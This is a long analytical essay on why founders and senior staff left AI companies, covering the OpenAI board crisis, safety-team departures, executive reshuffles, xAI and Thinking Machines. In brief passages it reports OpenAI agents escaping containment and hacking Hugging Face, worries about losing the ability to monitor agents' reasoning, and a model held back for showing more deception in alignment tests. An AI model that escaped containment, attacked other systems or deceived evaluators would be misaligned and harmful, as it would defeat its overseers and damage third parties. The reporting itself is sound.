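The simplest explanation for the letter is that the staff were loyal to Altman. Hundreds posted hearts in his support, and they demanded his return rather than a better search for his successor. The best evidence of loyalty is that Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered them jobs and without knowing whether anyone would follow. They stood to lose far more than the people who signed the letter on Monday alongside hundreds of others.

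Loyalty to Altman cannot explain why Murati and Sutskever signed the letter. Both had helped build the case against him, and neither withdrew it afterwards. Murati testified that he continued to put off decisions and tell people what they wanted to hear. The Star reports that in 2026 Sutskever still thought Altman's conduct had not been "conducive to any grand goal". Their signatures show that a person could want Altman back without trusting him, so the number of signatures does not measure how many people admired him.

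Money gave the staff another strong reason to sign. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a tender offer, in which employees of a private company can sell their shares to investors. The offer valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Some employees stood to make life-changing sums, and even those with nothing to sell yet could see how much their shares might be worth. The crisis put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman returned.

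Almost all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter, including most of those with little or nothing to sell in the tender offer. The company had roughly doubled its staff during 2023, so about half had been there for less than a year and fell into this group. This is some evidence that the tender offer was not the main motive, since if it had been, people with more to sell should have been keener to sign. It does not count against the broader financial explanation, that staff were protecting the future value of their shares.

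Sutskever testified that he was not concerned about losing his equity, though his lawyer would not let him say what it had been worth. He had an interest in denying a financial motive, and by May 2026 his stake was worth about $7 billion. His conduct does not rule out such a motive. Someone concerned mainly with money would be unlikely to risk the company's stability knowingly, but Sutskever's testimony about the staff suggests that he did not see the risk.

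Fear that the company would dissolve fits the testimony best. Sutskever said of his reversal, "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", according to CTech. Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Witnesses may prefer to remember that they were trying to save the company rather than their own positions, but these statements match what they did at the time. Early on Monday, for example, Murati asked Nadella to make a statement that would bring the team together, because she wanted to avoid losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and xAI.

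For most employees, this fear is hard to separate from financial interest, because OpenAI's shares would have been almost worthless if the staff had left. The best test is how they responded on Tuesday, when Scott publicly promised that Microsoft would match their compensation. This offered a way to protect their pay without saving OpenAI, so anyone who believed him and cared only about pay could have stopped worrying about who ran OpenAI. But the staff kept pressing for a settlement, and Business Insider reported that December that few had wanted to work at Microsoft. They evidently wanted to keep OpenAI itself, though Microsoft stock also offered less chance of a huge gain than shares in a fast-growing start-up.

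The same report described pressure on employees to sign. Someone who disliked Altman but wanted OpenAI to survive also had good reason to sign without any pressure, since a believable threat to leave was the quickest way to avoid having to leave. Loyalty probably best explains the first resignations, and fear of collapse best explains the reversals by Murati and Sutskever. By Monday the staff could have had almost any mix of motives, because all three were reasons to sign.

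### A narrow split and an untested threat

Altman's removal was a serious split in OpenAI's leadership, but the founders were less divided than the directors. Six of the eleven founders worked there in November 2023, including Karpathy, who had returned that year. Only Sutskever is known to have acted against Altman, and he needed three outside directors to do it. Zaremba was the fourth person to sign the employee letter calling for Altman's return.

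By the definition used for founding teams, the staff were extremely cohesive for five days, since nearly all of them acted together and very few left. But acting together carried unusually little risk, because they could sign without resigning, they had jobs waiting at Microsoft, and they knew that most of their colleagues had signed. Their cohesion would have faced a harder test if the directors had refused to give way and the staff had had to move. Some would probably have gone to Microsoft, others to Google or Anthropic, and some might have stayed with Shear, but nobody can tell from the letter how many would have followed Altman.

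Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had much less support, but they held out against the staff, the investors and Microsoft for longer than Sutskever did. They had no careers at OpenAI to protect, which made them harder to pressure but also left them with few allies inside the company and little idea of how its staff would react. A board with closer ties to the staff would have understood the risk better, but it might never have voted to remove Altman.

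The episode did lasting damage to relationships among the founders. When Altman returned, he wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever had been "joined at the hip" before the removal, and a lawyer for OpenAI said the two had tried and failed to repair their relationship. By October 2025, Sutskever had not spoken to Altman for ten months to a year, or to Brockman for about fifteen months.

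## How authority gathers in fewer hands after a split

Within a year of Altman's return, the two executives who had built the case against him had left OpenAI. Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and Murati in September. Murati's departure left the company with a leadership that had no ties to the attempted coup, which Fortune (2024) said investors would probably prefer. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, kept his seat on the board but had no job in the company.

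### The departures of 2024

Other safety researchers had started leaving OpenAI before Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike did. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures by mid-May 2024 among people known for their concern about AI safety. Five of the eight, including Sutskever, came from the Superalignment team, which he and Leike had led since July 2023. The team was looking for ways to control AI much more capable than people, and OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power.

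Leike publicly explained his resignation, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that his team had been "struggling for compute", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. He then joined Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had quit in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company. In the week Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI closed the Superalignment team and moved its work into other research groups.

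Four of the eight, Leike, Kokotajlo, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Cullen O'Keefe, appear not to have signed the staff letter of November 2023. Only about 3% of employees didn't sign, so if signing were unrelated to leaving, a group of eight would include about 0.25 non-signers on average. This doesn't prove that anyone pushed them out. Transformer chose the eight for their views on safety, and those views could explain both why the four didn't sign and why they left. Leike had also called on the board to resign. Still, employees who didn't sign had often left by the following May.

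OpenAI dismissed two of the eight, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said he was dismissed partly because of a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. OpenAI's staff ordinarily left at roughly 20% a year, so a group of 30 would lose about six people in a whole year. Kokotajlo is a critic and was estimating from outside, but even if he was off by several people, the loss was far above normal. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and described "people sort of individually giving up". Hirschman would expect discontented members to behave this way when leaving is easy and complaining has just failed.

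The reasons for the other senior exits are less clear. Schulman went to Anthropic in August, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and do hands-on technical work again. He added that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. Moving to a rival suggests some dissatisfaction, but there is no public evidence of a quarrel. Murati wrote that she wanted time and space for her own exploration. She later testified that she could not trust Altman's words, so conflict was probably part of her reason, though she had worked under him for ten months after his return. Two other research leaders, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, announced their exits the same day she did, and Altman said the three had decided independently.

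Even Brockman began a sabbatical the week Schulman left, Fortune (2024) reported. An observer that month could reasonably have guessed that he would be the next to leave, but he returned in November.

Responsibility for the remaining safety work kept changing hands. In July 2024 OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from its models. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in spring 2025 to become what he called an intern on a healthcare project, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI then spread the team's work across several groups and put safety governance under one committee, whose chair would change every year. A company spokesperson said the rotation would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. Intended or not, the rotation also makes it harder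 for any one safety leader to gain enough standing to resist the chief executive.

### Brockman's wider job

For more than a year after Murati left, Altman gave more authority to other people. The Verge Today's *Openai leadership change* describes how, in March 2025, he put Lightcap in charge of day-to-day operations and turned to technical direction himself. Fidji Simo, who had run the grocery delivery company Instacart, joined that summer to lead OpenAI's applications business. Authority began to return to fewer people in April 2026, when Simo and another executive fell ill.

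| Executive | What changed in 2026 | Reason given | Who took over the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidji Simo, applications and later AGI deployment | Medical leave in April, part-time adviser from July | Worsening chronic illness | Brockman took products; three other executives shared the business side |
| Kate Rouch, marketing | Stepped down in April | Health | Gary Briggs, temporarily |
| Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Moved to special projects in April, announced his exit in August | To start something new | Mostly Denise Dresser |
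| Denise Dresser, chief revenue officer | Left in August | A change in what the job required | Dali Rajic, hired from the security company Wiz |
| Sachin Katti, head of computing infrastructure | Left in November, remaining an adviser | To build something new | Uday Ruddarraju, reporting to Brockman |

Simo appears to have stepped down simply because she was ill. *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that her condition worsened during her leave. When Brockman's control of product strategy became official in May, OpenAI said Simo had worked on the reorganisation herself and would return (The Decoder, *Greg Brockman consolidates OpenAI's product teams to build an "agentic future"*). The company was combining ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers into one team, so Brockman gained a larger product organisation than the one Simo had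 left.

Lightcap's departure is harder to classify. He wrote that he believed in OpenAI "more than ever", but he had lost the operating job four months earlier (Bloomberg, *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, adds that Lightcap had probably made a large sum from a recent sale of employee shares. A smaller job, a new idea and enough money to pursue it could each have been reason enough to leave after eight years. Katti gave a similar reason for leaving after about a year, and he stayed on as an adviser, which makes a serious quarrel less likely.

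Brockman called Dresser in August to tell her that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*. In public he praised her for leading the revenue organisation through "a formative period" and presented the change as one of corporate focus. An unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. But Dresser had been in the job for only about eight months, and the source may well have been close to the people removing those leaders. A week later one of her senior sales managers, Kaylin Voss, resigned, as The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns* reported. Both women had come from Salesforce, so Voss may simply have followed her boss out.

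None of these five executives had publicly challenged Altman or Brockman over control or the mission. Their exits are therefore poor evidence of a split, but they changed who ran the company. In *AI: OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO*, Parekh (2026) draws on reporting by The Verge to describe how each round of changes widened Brockman's authority, until he ran product and nearly all of the commercial operation and answered only to Altman. In November he also took over the computing organisation. Asked about the turnover, Brockman replied, "I'm a constant", and said the same of Altman, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

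Authority gathered mostly through reporting lines. As the table shows, Brockman personally took over only part of one executive's work, and most of the other jobs went to named successors. OpenAI split up at least one job, dividing its data centre chief's duties among three executives before he left, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*, relaying Fortune, places the applied division under Brockman but research under Mark Chen.

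Parekh sees a research lab turning itself into an ordinary operating company before it sells shares to the public. That is plausible, because OpenAI was trailing Anthropic among business customers and had good reasons to want fewer people arguing over product decisions. But OpenAI could have given the job to any capable manager. Altman gave it to the co-founder who had resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023, and that history probably influenced his choice.

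Turnover was high at other companies too. Forlini reports that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in the same week that Lightcap announced his exit. If Hassabis also left Google, one of DeepMind's three founders remains, not two as counted above, and its founder departure rate doubles to about 5% a year.

### Three dismissals and a resignation

OpenAI lost more of its safety leadership in the summer of 2026. Axios lists the departures of head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke, former safety committee chair Sandhini Agarwal, chief futurist Joshua Achiam and head of ethics Chloé Bakalar. None is on record as leaving in protest. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni.

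The three had helped investigate an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that examined the incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI verbally gave him one reason for firing him, the way he had communicated with METR, and no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

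On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety committees, which Engadget covered in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They wrote that they had acted within "the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They denied being the source of a press article about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. They wrote that Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident and had told an executive. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. They feared that the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak".

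OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They wrote that the firings "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed with the three researchers about monitoring and said contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready.

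OpenAI may have evidence that would justify the dismissals, but it has not published any. Employers often have fair reasons to keep such evidence private, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version being believed. The two accounts also overlap, because OpenAI could sincerely have punished the three for how they handled information that was about safety. Its agreement with their recommendations will be more credible once it has signed the contracts and the assessors have published findings unwelcome to OpenAI.

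The dismissals could make colleagues more cautious even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. If Korbak's description is right, other researchers cannot tell which conversations with METR would get them fired, so the safest response is to talk to METR less. Clear written rules would reduce this effect without requiring OpenAI to disclose anything about the three cases. In its reply, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company instead promised to tolerate "good-faith mistakes", which leaves managers to decide what counts as good faith.

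David Robinson resigned in the same week as the dismissals. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, led the writing of safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped draft the framework OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is too risky to release, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. On 3 October The Atlantic published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

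Robinson criticized OpenAI's method of releasing a system, finding problems and then strengthening its safeguards. He argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable, with worse failures as the models improve. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slower planning and several layers of protection. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes his view that the moment needed a humility that "isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". He also thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

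By the standard used for founders, Robinson's exit is good evidence of a disagreement over purpose, since he named the disagreement and gave up a senior job over it. He acknowledged that he had hired a public relations firm, which has little bearing on whether he was right, though critics may hold it against him. Neither he nor the three researchers belonged to the group that ran OpenAI, but they matter here because they could tell that group, from inside the company, that it was wrong.

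### xAI's second start

Musk, xAI's dominant owner, controlled the company from the beginning, so nobody had to win a fight for control. Four of the other eleven founders had left before SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba posted friendly farewells a week later.

On 11 February Musk wrote that he had reorganised xAI to move faster and that this had "required parting ways with some people". He divided the company into four main teams and put Toby Pohlen in charge of Macrohard, a project to make AI agents do the work of a software company. Pohlen left within weeks. In March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. He said the same had happened at Tesla. By the end of the month his remaining co-founders had left.

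Musk's statements suggest that he dismissed at least some of the founders. The Financial Times reported in March that managers from SpaceX and Tesla were reviewing the work of xAI's staff and removing people they found inadequate. But Musk did not say which founders he had dismissed, and a leader whose founders are leaving may want people to think the departures were his decision. Someone who expects to be dismissed can also resign first, so the distinction between resignation and dismissal may not mean much here.

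Pressure to perform is a related explanation. The Financial Times reported that Ba left after tension over demands to improve xAI's models, which Musk thought were falling behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the one case of ill health, Greg Yang wrote that he had probably caught Lyme disease long before, but that the symptoms became noticeable only after he had worked himself hard building xAI. His working conditions may therefore have contributed to his exit.

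The merger could have made leaving easier by converting xAI shares into shares in SpaceX, a larger company whose employees could often sell some of their stock. This would help explain why so many founders left in February and March rather than a year earlier. It doesn't explain why none of them wanted to stay, and a founder who cared mainly about money had reason to wait for SpaceX's expected listing if their shares were still vesting. The founders' vesting terms are not public, so outsiders can't properly test this explanation.

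New ventures explain some earlier exits, such as Igor Babuschkin's move into funding AI safety, but they explain less about the last ones. Kroiss, Dai and Zhang launched Epochal about eight months after leaving, but they might also have started a company if they had been pushed out. Most likely, Musk's dissatisfaction drove most of the exits in February and March, while the merger gave him an occasion to act and gave the founders money to leave with. Ross Nordeen's departure fits this explanation. He had worked for Musk at Tesla and helped with the takeover of Twitter, so a lack of personal loyalty is unlikely to have been the problem.

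### Comparing OpenAI and xAI

The two histories suggest a pattern: people who challenge the leader leave, the leader merges or reassigns their posts, and the remaining members depend on the leader more. Each company fits only part of it. OpenAI lost its challengers in 2024 and narrowed its management in 2026, but Altman shared out authority in between. Illness and competition explain the 2026 change at least as well as the failed attempt to remove him does. At xAI the posts changed hands quickly, but there is no public evidence that any of Musk's eleven cofounders had challenged him for control.

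Musk and Altman also differed in who could still stop them. Musk could overrule all eleven of his colleagues before they left, so their departures removed advice and perhaps some restraint, but no formal check. Altman never owned OpenAI and needed the backing of directors, staff and investors, who all learned from the failed attempt to remove him how damaging another would be. His position became stronger mainly because they were less willing to use their power.

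OpenAI's board is the best evidence against this pattern. It had three members just after the crisis but soon grew larger than it had been before, adding directors from medicine, law, the military and academic computer science. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that the board's safety committee could halt a release. More people therefore have formal power to restrain Altman now than in 2023. But directors who joined after watching the staff defeat their predecessors may hesitate to use that power, because they know a confrontation could end the same way.

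OpenAI has also shown some restraint since its critics left. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in alignment tests and showed more deception, according to Voice of Sikkim. Someone inside the company must have reported the problems to people who could cancel the release. This counts against the idea that a smaller leadership stops listening. It is weaker evidence about how leaders respond when bad news concerns them, as it did in 2023.

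OpenAI went on to release GPT-6 Astra, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 rose by about 50% to $10 billion, though Sostav notes that it still had large operating losses. xAI kept releasing versions of its Grok models after every founder except Musk had left. These cases show that an AI company can keep functioning after losing founders once it has money, computers and hundreds of trained staff. A leader who has learned this can concede less to the next senior colleague who threatens to quit.

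The claim that remaining members depend more on the leader is the hardest to confirm. Rajic and Ruddarraju owe their present jobs to the current leadership and lack the standing of founders. But Mint's *Who is Uday Ruddarraju?* notes that Ruddarraju helped build one of the world's largest AI computing clusters at xAI before he joined OpenAI, so he could presumably find work at any rival. People like him may be quite free to quit, even if they have little power to remove a leader.

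### Smaller, or only quieter

A smaller group has fewer pairs of people who could fall out. Twelve founders form 66 pairs, while two people form only one. But a quarrel among the few who are left does more damage. When Altman had several deputies of similar rank, he could lose one and divide the work among the others. If he and Brockman fell out now, the company would lose the one person who heads its products, sales and computing. Their partnership is probably more stable than the board of 2023 was, because it has survived a serious test, but Altman also depends on Brockman more than he used to.

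Outsiders can easily mistake fear for agreement. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a leading group is united or divided, and that a united group never produces a public complaint. In an open company, a divided group has, say, an 80% chance of producing one within a year. After a year of silence, the chance that the group is divided falls from 50% to about 17%:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17.

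If people are afraid to speak and the chance of a complaint is only 20%, the same silent year leaves the figure at about 44%, so the observer has learned almost nothing. These numbers are invented, but they show why the dispute about Wang, Korbak and Balesni matters to people outside OpenAI, whatever the truth about the dismissals.

The economist Timur Kuran made a related argument about governments in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). When people hide what they think, they underestimate how many others agree with them, and a regime can look secure until a small event reveals the discontent. Roughly the reverse happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when employees could see from public signatures that they would not be leaving alone.

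Leike, Kokotajlo, Robinson and the three researchers all criticised OpenAI in public, and Sutskever and Murati testified under oath. But they said the most damaging things after they had left, when they could no longer vote, withhold their work or correct a decision before it took effect. xAI's founders have said much less. Musk is the only founder still at the company, so a quarrel among founders can no longer divide it, but no other founder could take over if he died, lost interest or made a serious mistake.

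## Offers from rivals and the decision to stay or leave

Many people who left these companies had a new job within days, often with a competitor and on better pay. A departure for a better offer shrinks a founding team as much as one caused by a quarrel, but it may have nothing to do with how the members felt about each other.

A member who is thinking of leaving has to compare what the company offers with what is available elsewhere. Let *P* be the pay the member expects inside, *I* the value of having influence over the work, *M* the value of the company's purpose, and *L* whatever the member would forfeit by leaving, mostly shares not yet earned. The member stays while

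*P* + *I* + *M* + *L* > *X*,

where *X* is the exit option, including any influence and purpose the new job offers.

Suppose a researcher values pay at $10 million a year, influence at $5 million, purpose (*M*) at $10 million and the forfeited shares at $5 million. The total is $30 million, so the researcher would reject an outside offer worth $25 million but accept one worth $40 million, even while still trusting everyone and believing in the mission. If the researcher loses faith in the leader and *M* falls to zero, the total drops to $20 million and the $25 million offer is enough. Outsiders would see much the same announcement for either departure. People don't really put dollar values on their convictions, but the example shows why it matters whether someone left for more money or, like Coxon, for less.

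### The market for researchers

Industry sources told Reuters in May 2025 that between a few dozen and about a thousand people could make an outsized difference to a leading AI model. Reuters also reported that OpenAI had offered retention bonuses of $2 million and at least $20 million in extra equity to some researchers who were interested in joining Safe Superintelligence. Some of them had to stay only a year to collect the whole bonus.

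Meta drove up pay offers that summer, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was recruiting for a new superintelligence laboratory. Most of the well-known figures for these offers come from competitors or unnamed sources, and Meta disputed nearly all of them.

| Who received the offers | Reported terms | Meta's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI staff, according to Altman | Signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay | Its technology chief told staff that Altman was being dishonest, and that such sums were for a few senior roles and were not simple signing bonuses |
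| Researchers for the new laboratory, according to Wired | Up to $300 million over four years | Others had misrepresented the size and structure of the packages |
| Thinking Machines staff, according to Wired | $200–500 million over four years for several people, over $1 billion for one | It had approached only a handful of people and made one sizeable offer, and the details were wrong |
| Andrew Tulloch, according to The Wall Street Journal | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | The description was "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

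Altman had reason to overstate Meta's offers, because large figures would make anyone who left look greedy, while Meta had reason to understate them, because thousands of its existing engineers might ask for the same. The largest totals also depended on bonuses and on Meta's share price. Still, Meta acknowledged one sizeable offer, and The New York Times reported that a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, had accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down half as much. Even if the headline figures were several times too high, the actual offers would still be far above what most start-ups can pay.

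Amodei said in July 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individuals, because doing so would be unfair to colleagues who were just as good. SignalFire had already found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. Anthropic's mission may have attracted them, but so may the rapidly rising value of its shares.

A well-known researcher can also start a company. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion over two years, an average of about $800 million each. Fewer than 35% of them had released anything commercial. A founder who falls out with a leader can therefore get funding for a rival company before having anything to sell.

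### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati's co-founders, all from OpenAI, had already shown that they were willing to leave an employer, and OpenAI knew what they could do.

According to The Wall Street Journal, Zuckerberg offered to buy Thinking Machines in 2025, and when Murati refused, Meta approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. Meta denied any interest in buying the company. In late July, Wired reported that nobody had accepted an offer. This suggests strong cohesion, but the company had just raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, and its staff had reason to think their shares would rise.

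Tulloch stayed until October, when he left for Meta, where he had worked for about eleven years before joining OpenAI. Thinking Machines said he left for personal reasons. His final terms are not public and outsiders don't know what changed after the summer, so money is an obvious but unconfirmed explanation.

The next departures were more hostile. On Wednesday 14 January 2026, Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, its chief technology officer, and that Soumith Chintala would replace him. Fidji Simo of OpenAI then announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz. She wrote that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

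The companies gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. The publication Core Memory reported that Murati told staff she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, an extract from a Wired article, quotes a source who said that Thinking Machines' leaders believed he had committed serious misconduct the previous year. The source said this had broken Murati's trust in him, and that she fired him over later problems before she knew he was going to OpenAI. Simo wrote in a memo to OpenAI's staff, quoted by Kahn and Goldman, that Zoph told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that she fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about Zoph's ethics.

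The allegations against Zoph are unverified. Neither company has published evidence about them, and Zoph did not respond on the record to Kahn and Goldman. Each company also had a reason to favor its own account. Thinking Machines would rather have dismissed an executive than lost him, and OpenAI would rather have recruited him than hired him after a dismissal. Their accounts of the timing could both be accurate, because Simo did not claim that Zoph had told Murati where he was going. Murati could have known he might leave without knowing that he would join OpenAI.

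Whichever account is closer to the truth, trust between the chief executive and a co-founder had broken down, so this was a split. The evidence of a split with Metz and Schoenholz is much weaker. Nobody accused them of anything, and if OpenAI had been arranging the hires for weeks, they were probably planning to leave before Murati dismissed Zoph.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines' staff told Kahn and Goldman that the exits "have more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also described some frustration over unclear product plans, since resolved, and suggested that Simo had seen a chance to damage Murati's fundraising. Kahn and Goldman add that younger laboratories may struggle to get enough chips, which can put off even researchers who have no complaints about their pay or colleagues. At least two more researchers were reportedly leaving that week.

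Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in July 2026 for a different reason. She wrote to colleagues that constant stress and work had pushed her "beyond what my health can sustain physically" (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). She had felt guilty about taking sick leave while the company rushed to release its first open-weight model, according to *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026). OpenAI confirmed within days that she was returning to lead research on AI that helps improve AI.

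Lilian Weng cited her health when she left Thinking Machines Lab, then returned to OpenAI the next day. Huxiu's *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026) reports that she wrote in the same note that she did not want to be a co-founder in her next job. She wanted to keep doing research without being responsible for a whole company. On the available evidence, her move was ordinary turnover, although its speed could make illness look like a polite excuse. It also shows that a founder's influence can be a burden.

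Weng has left, so only Murati and Schulman remain of the company's six founders. This updates the earlier count, which was based on reports from January, and raises the company's founder departure rate from 38% to about 54% a year. Across the six founding teams, 25 of the 42 positions are now empty.

Huxiu also reports that 13 of the company's original 42 staff had left by July. If the 42 include the six founders, nine of the other 36 left in about 17 months, or roughly 20% a year, close to the rate at OpenAI. The founders left more than twice as fast as the people they hired, despite their larger stakes. Rivals probably bid hardest for the founders because they are the best known and losing them alarms investors most.

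Tulloch left Meta in September 2026, after about eleven months. In *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Albergotti (2026) found no clear reason for the departure, though a person briefed on the matter said Tulloch had been delaying it until Meta launched its Muse models. If Meta really had offered him $1.5 billion over six years, paid out evenly, he would have earned about 15% of it. Either the package was very different from that description or the money was not enough to keep him.

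Thinking Machines could still attract money after losing four of its six founders. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported in September that the company was seeking at least $1 billion at a valuation of $40 billion or more. By early November the planned sum had grown to $5 billion, according to the Russian technology site iXBT, which cited Business Insider, but the deal had not closed. Several leading engineers had left in the preceding months as competitors offered much higher pay. The company had been discussing a valuation of $50 billion a year earlier, so the departures may have lowered its valuation, but investors evidently didn't think they had ruined it.

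### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that Meta had offered to buy his company, Safe Superintelligence, while the company was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He said he refused but Daniel Gross "in some sense said yes". According to Sutskever, Gross gained a good deal of money he could use soon, and nobody else from the company joined Meta. Gross wrote warmly about the company and its future in his farewell note.

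Gross's exit is poor evidence of a split. Sutskever's remark suggests that the two men valued an early payout differently, which doesn't mean they distrusted each other. If Gross wanted to accept Meta's bid, they also disagreed about whether to sell the company, but neither man has said so.

According to Sutskever and The Wall Street Journal, Meta asked to buy each of these laboratories and, after its leader refused, hired one of its founders. A leader can refuse to sell the company, but each member of the founding team decides individually whether to accept a job offer and can do so without persuading the others.

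Safe Superintelligence kept growing after Gross left. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) describes its July agreement for access to Nvidia's newest computing systems. Singh, again citing The Economist, reports that Nvidia invested $5 billion, bringing total funding to $8 billion. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total at $7 billion in August and suggested that a first product might be near. No other founder is known to have left.

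### Leaving Google with its money

Google lost several of its best-known researchers in the summer of 2026, and none of them left in open conflict. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, went to OpenAI in June. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid billions of dollars to hire him and his team from the start-up he led. In the same week that Shazeer left, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis in 2024, said he was joining Anthropic.

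On 5 August Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le left Google to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation, to have AI run the cycle of proposing, testing and learning from experiments. Dean had been at Google for 27 years. He said they had been working on different things but had all begun to see that AI might automate this cycle, according to The Indian Express' *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind’s top researchers* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, praised Dean and Ghemawat and announced that Google would be a founding investor and supply cloud computing.

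CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, was still backing the founders in December, when it took part in the start-up's $1.2 billion funding round. The start-up then had 43 people. Its four founders had worked together for between 14 and 30 years, according to Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026), and they left Google together. The group was very cohesive even though it didn't stay at Google, and a count of four departures would not show that cohesion.

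On the same day, Alphabet announced that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, with few people reporting to him, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily management. Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that he wanted to concentrate on it. He is still one of DeepMind's two remaining founders, but he has less authority over the laboratory.

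There may have been more tension than these announcements suggest. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that some people who had worked with Hassabis thought he often put science ahead of making money, and that leaders of Google's cloud business welcomed his successor. Gemini was also late, and Alphabet did not explain why the changes came on the same day. But disagreement about priorities is common in a large company. Alphabet's investment in Discovery Loop is some evidence that its relations with the four founders were good, though it might have invested to keep a share of their success even if it resented losing them.

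### Shares, sales and silence

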